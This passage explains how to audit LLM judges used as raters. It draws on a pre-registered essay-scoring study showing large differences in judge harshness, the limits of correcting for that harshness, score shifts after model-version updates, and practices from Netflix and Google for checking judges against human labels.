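Rating scales need a separate check, because a judge can put outputs in roughly the right order and still give them all the wrong scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* tested this in a pre-registered audit, in which the researcher fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. Twelve judges scored 977 Portuguese essays from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest averaged 189 points below them.

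The judges' correlations with the human scores were nearly the same, from 0.47 to 0.56. Correlation doesn't measure harshness, because subtracting 189 points from every score leaves it unchanged. On sets of English essays, two trained human raters differed in harshness by about 1% of the scale, while the judges' harshness varied by 15–33% of it.

This matters whenever the shop uses a cutoff, such as sending every reply below 3 to staff. With a pass mark of 600, one harsh judge wrongly failed 56% of all the essays, going by the human scores. The researcher then measured the judge's average error on 100 essays with human scores and subtracted it from the judge's scores. Wrong fails dropped to 10% of all essays, but wrong passes rose from 1% to 16%, so the judge still put about a quarter of the essays on the wrong side of the mark.

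This adjustment cut the panel's typical error from 191 points to 167 with ten human-scored essays, and to 160 with 100. A fixed adjustment can't remove all the error, because some judges were harsher on good essays than on weak ones. All the judges showed this pattern on two of the four English sets, but it was reversed on one set.

The audit also tested whether correcting for harshness changes which judges agree best with people, but did not show that it does. The largest reversal between two judges was 0.029 on a version of kappa that penalises near misses less, and chance alone could produce reversals of up to 0.107. So the test rules out only large effects. It also ranked only the judges, not the systems they assess.

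### Checking again after a change

A new version of the judge can move the scores more than a new version of the bot. At MagicSchool, a provider's update to one judge cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the products hadn't become less accurate. In the essay audit, all five changes of model version changed how harshly the judge scored. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered scores by 133 points, enough to look like a collapse in the quality of students' writing.

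The shop can guard against this by keeping a fixed set of replies with staff grades and running the old and new judges on it before switching. In the essay audit, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, but the smallest, 19 points, needed about 100. The number needed depends on how much the difference between the two judges' grades varies from reply to reply. If that difference has a standard deviation of 0.6 points on a scale of 1 to 5, 20 replies give an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 0.4 points. Detecting a shift of 0.17 points with the same probability would take 100 replies.

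A fixed set won't include the new kinds of questions customers start asking, so the shop also needs fresh labels. FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026) describes how Netflix does this for a judge that checks AI-written reasons for recommending a title. People label about 300 items a week, and Netflix tunes the judge again if its verdicts drift from theirs. During tuning, Netflix also compares the judge's reasons for rejecting an item with the reasons people gave. A person has to approve any change to the criteria. Netflix hasn't published figures on how well this works.

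*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google recommends a three-part audit: run the judge several times on the same outputs, compare its judgments with those of human experts using a measure that corrects for chance, such as kappa, and use several judges. Google suggests giving each criterion its own judge and running at least two different models on the same output. Growing disagreement between the models can then warn of a problem before anyone has labelled new outputs.

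Agreement among LLM judges doesn't mean they are right, because models can agree for the wrong reasons. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated.
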